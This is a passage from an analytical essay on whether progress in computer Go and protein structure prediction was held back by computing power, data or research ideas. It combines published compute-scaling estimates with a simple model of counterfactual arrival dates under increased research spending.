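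Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely performance tracked computing power. Among Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with 246 more Elo points, and differences in computing accounted for 49% of the variation in strength. For protein structure prediction, a tenfold increase was associated with 6.7 more points of GDT_TS, and computing accounted for 87% of the variation. The protein result is based on only five systems, two of them versions of AlphaFold, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers they checked reported the amount of computing used.

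These figures probably overstate the effect of computing power, since the teams with the most of it often had newer methods as well. The 2020 AlphaFold used about 30 times as much training compute as the 2018 version. At 6.7 points for each tenfold increase, that would add 10 points, about a third of the actual improvement on the hardest targets.

The history of individual ideas partly supports Shulman. Monte Carlo tree search would have been little use on the computers of 1993. But direct coupling analysis needed more protein sequences, not faster computers, and large Go networks appeared six years after a consumer graphics card could have trained them.

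In the same comment thread, the writer Gwern called this kind of lag normal, because research on a method can start seriously only once the computing is available and then takes time to produce anything. If so, the six-year wait is the part that a larger research budget might have shortened.

Even where Shulman is right about hardware, money also matters, because researchers can only experiment on the machines they have, and those depend on their budget as well as on the state of technology. A team with ten times the usual computing budget would have worked with machines that other teams could afford only four years later on the long-run price trend, or about eight years later on the GPU trend. If better hardware leads to new ideas, buying it earlier should produce some of those ideas sooner.

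### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky's essay responds to a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra assumed that better methods halve the computing needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to the past. About ten years passed between 2006 and AlphaGo, enough for three or four halvings, so if the assumption holds, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing.

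The challenge is meant to refute the idea that computing power and ideas are interchangeable at a steady rate, so that a team with old methods can always catch up by buying more machines. Yudkowsky thinks this idea is plainly false. If he is right, a large hardware budget in 2006 could not have substituted for research.

A rough calculation supports Yudkowsky on tree search. AlphaGo with both networks switched off is a reasonable stand-in for a program of the late 2000s, and it was rated 1,457 on 48 processors. Sixteen of the 1,202-processor machines that beat Fan Hui would have had 400 times as many processors. At 246 points for each tenfold increase, that adds 640 points, for a total of about 2,100, compared with Fan Hui's 2,908. The estimate leaves out the GPUs, but it overstates the gain from more processors, because Go programs gained less and less from each doubling.

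None of the replies included an attempt to build such a program. The most useful came from Mark Xu, who suggested that more computing power helps each method only within a certain range, beyond which the gains fall off steeply. Within an old method's range, a new one may be only moderately better, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one has stopped.

Go fits the first part of Xu's account well. Tree search programs were reaching their limits by 2010, while neural networks continued to improve with size. At the smallest sizes, the networks of 2014 were hardly better than those of 2008, as the account predicts. But the account fails if it covers only the computing needed to run a finished program, since even a home computer from 1995 could have run KataGo, very slowly, and played far better than any program available then. The account holds only if the computing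 used in training is included.

Xu's answer implies that the methods of 2006 would have stopped benefiting from more computing, which largely concedes the challenge. It preserves the claim that most progress came from hardware by crediting hardware for the extra computing that a new method can use. That division of credit is reasonable, but it would not have helped a team in 2006 with a large machine and an old method. Kosoy pointed out that Xu's model also requires researchers to find a suitable method soon after the computing for it becomes available, but in Go they took at least six years.

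*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives a reason to expect that the steady rate won't hold. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra's slower rate is an adjustment of that figure. But measurements like this begin only once some system has reached the target, and the largest reductions in computing may come earlier, when a new method makes an impossible task possible, though only with a great deal of computing. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing video games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's computing. They did not test this, but DQN is already seven years newer than the technology Yudkowsky allows.

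The challenge is harder to judge if "2006 technology" includes neural networks. Yudkowsky points out that researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train deep ones and thought stacking a dozen layers was hopeless. Yet the results of 2014 suggest that a wide, shallow network trained with old methods might do better than Yudkowsky expects. Training such a network, as proposed earlier, would test this.

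Even a successful test would not show that a team could have won much earlier. Until about 2015, a $10 million machine could not have provided sixteen times the training compute of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, with the tenfold allowance used earlier for failed attempts and inefficient hardware. On that budget, a team would have done better to spend the years before then looking for better ideas.

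### Ideas that only work at scale

Recent experiments with language models suggest another way a shortage of computing could delay ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, which together cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

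They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending these trends gives a gap of about 77 times for the large training runs of 2017 and 350 times for those of 2023.

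Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in total. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, two changes that help more as models grow. Their largest network had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models, and a small error in the trend would change them a lot.

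Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found more progress that does not depend on scale. In their tests, one group of changes made even small models up to 3.5 times as efficient. Another group made smaller models worse than the standard design and matched it only as the models grew.

A researcher with a small computer could easily try an idea of that second kind, see it fail, and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on computing can stop people from discovering good methods as well as from using them. This would make money more valuable than the price of a final training run suggests, because a richer team could test ideas at a size where they work.

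In Go, the small networks of 2008 looked unpromising, which gave a misleading impression of what larger ones could do. A single graphics card from 2008 would have been enough to show the difference, so the need for scale doesn't explain why nobody with a graphics card tried a larger network.

The design of the 2020 AlphaFold could also have shown promise without large-scale computing. OpenFold, the rebuilt version, reached 90% of its final accuracy after 3% of its training time. By the earlier price estimates, a $100,000 machine bought in 2015 could have done that much training in about ten days. A modest laboratory could have seen that the design was good if somebody had thought of it, so the field probably lacked the idea rather than the means to test it.

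### A model of arrival dates

These arguments can be combined in a simple model. A result arrives when the last of its requirements is ready:

arrival date = the latest of (computing date, data date, ideas date)

Extra research money brings the ideas date forward:

ideas date = start + D ÷ S^λ

D is the number of years the ideas actually took from the starting date, S is spending as a multiple of actual spending, and λ is an exponent between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 would mean ten times the money made research ten times as fast. The true value is probably well below that, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others, as AlphaGo's value network had to wait for its policy network. Economists usually assume such diminishing returns, and Thompson and colleagues give computing, labour and other equipment each an exponent below 1.

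Ten times the spending makes research about twice as fast if the exponent is 0.3, and about four times as fast if it is 0.6. Nobody has measured the exponent for Go or proteins, so both values are only illustrations.

Suppose that tenfold spending on Go had begun at the start of 2006. The ideas actually took another ten years, so they would have been ready in 2011 with the lower exponent and in mid-2008 with the higher one. There were already enough game records. If computers became powerful enough in 2010, the cautious end of the earlier estimate, a program would have beaten a top professional in 2011 with the lower exponent and in 2010 with the higher one. With the higher exponent, the ideas would have been ready about eighteen months before the computers.

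The level of spending beyond which more research money is useless is

S = (D ÷ years until the computing date)^(1/λ).

For a start in 2006, hardware becomes the limit once spending reaches (10 ÷ 4)^(1/λ) times its actual level, which is about 21 times if the exponent λ is 0.3 and 4.6 times if it is 0.6. The multiple is lower with the higher exponent because research money is more effective.

The table shows the same calculation for other starting dates, always with tenfold spending. For proteins, the calculation uses 2020 as the year the ideas were actually ready and 2014 as the year the data were ready, meaning that typical hard targets had enough known relatives. The year in brackets is when the ideas would have been ready.

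| Extra spending starts | Go, exponent 0.3 | Go, exponent 0.6 | Proteins, exponent 0.3 | Proteins, exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2010 (2003) | 2010 (1996) | 2014 (2005) | 2014 (1997) |
| 2000 | 2010 (2008) | 2010 (2004) | 2014 (2010) | 2014 (2005) |
| 2006 | 2011 (2011) | 2010 (2008) | 2014 (2013) | 2014 (2009) |
| 2010 | 2013 (2013) | 2011 (2011) | 2015 (2015) | 2014 (2012) |

In this model, starting in 1990 instead of 2000 would not have solved either problem sooner. With either start date, the ideas would have been ready before the computing power for Go and before the data for proteins.

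The model understates the value of early research in one respect, because it treats the date when enough computing becomes affordable as fixed. Better methods reduce the computing a system needs, and a fourfold reduction, for example, brings that date forward by more than two years on the long-run price trend. A project waiting for hardware could also have spent some of its research budget on a larger machine.

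The calculation is too optimistic in a more important respect, because it assumes that extra money speeds up all the necessary ideas. Many of them came from outside the two fields, and a Go budget would not have paid for research on image recognition. Suppose a Go team had to wait for AlexNet in late 2012 before it took large networks seriously, and money could speed up only the work after that. Tenfold spending would then have produced a winning program in the middle of 2014 with the lower exponent, or in the second half of 2013 with the higher one. If a protein team had to wait for the transformer in 2017, the corresponding dates would be early 2019 and spring 2018.

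The choice between these versions matters more than the exponent. With spending from 2006 and an exponent of 0.3, the Go result comes five years early if the team could have discovered the value of large networks itself, and less than two years early if it had to learn this from AlexNet. The gap is wider for proteins, where the result comes about six years early in the first case and less than two in the second.

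Multiplying spending by ten would also have been far cheaper for Go than for structure prediction. If the whole Go field amounted to ten full-time programmers at $100,000 each, ten times as many would have cost $10 million a year. Structure prediction employed perhaps 100 to 300 researchers, so the same increase would have cost $100–300 million a year in salaries alone. A single new team the size of DeepMind's would have cost far less.
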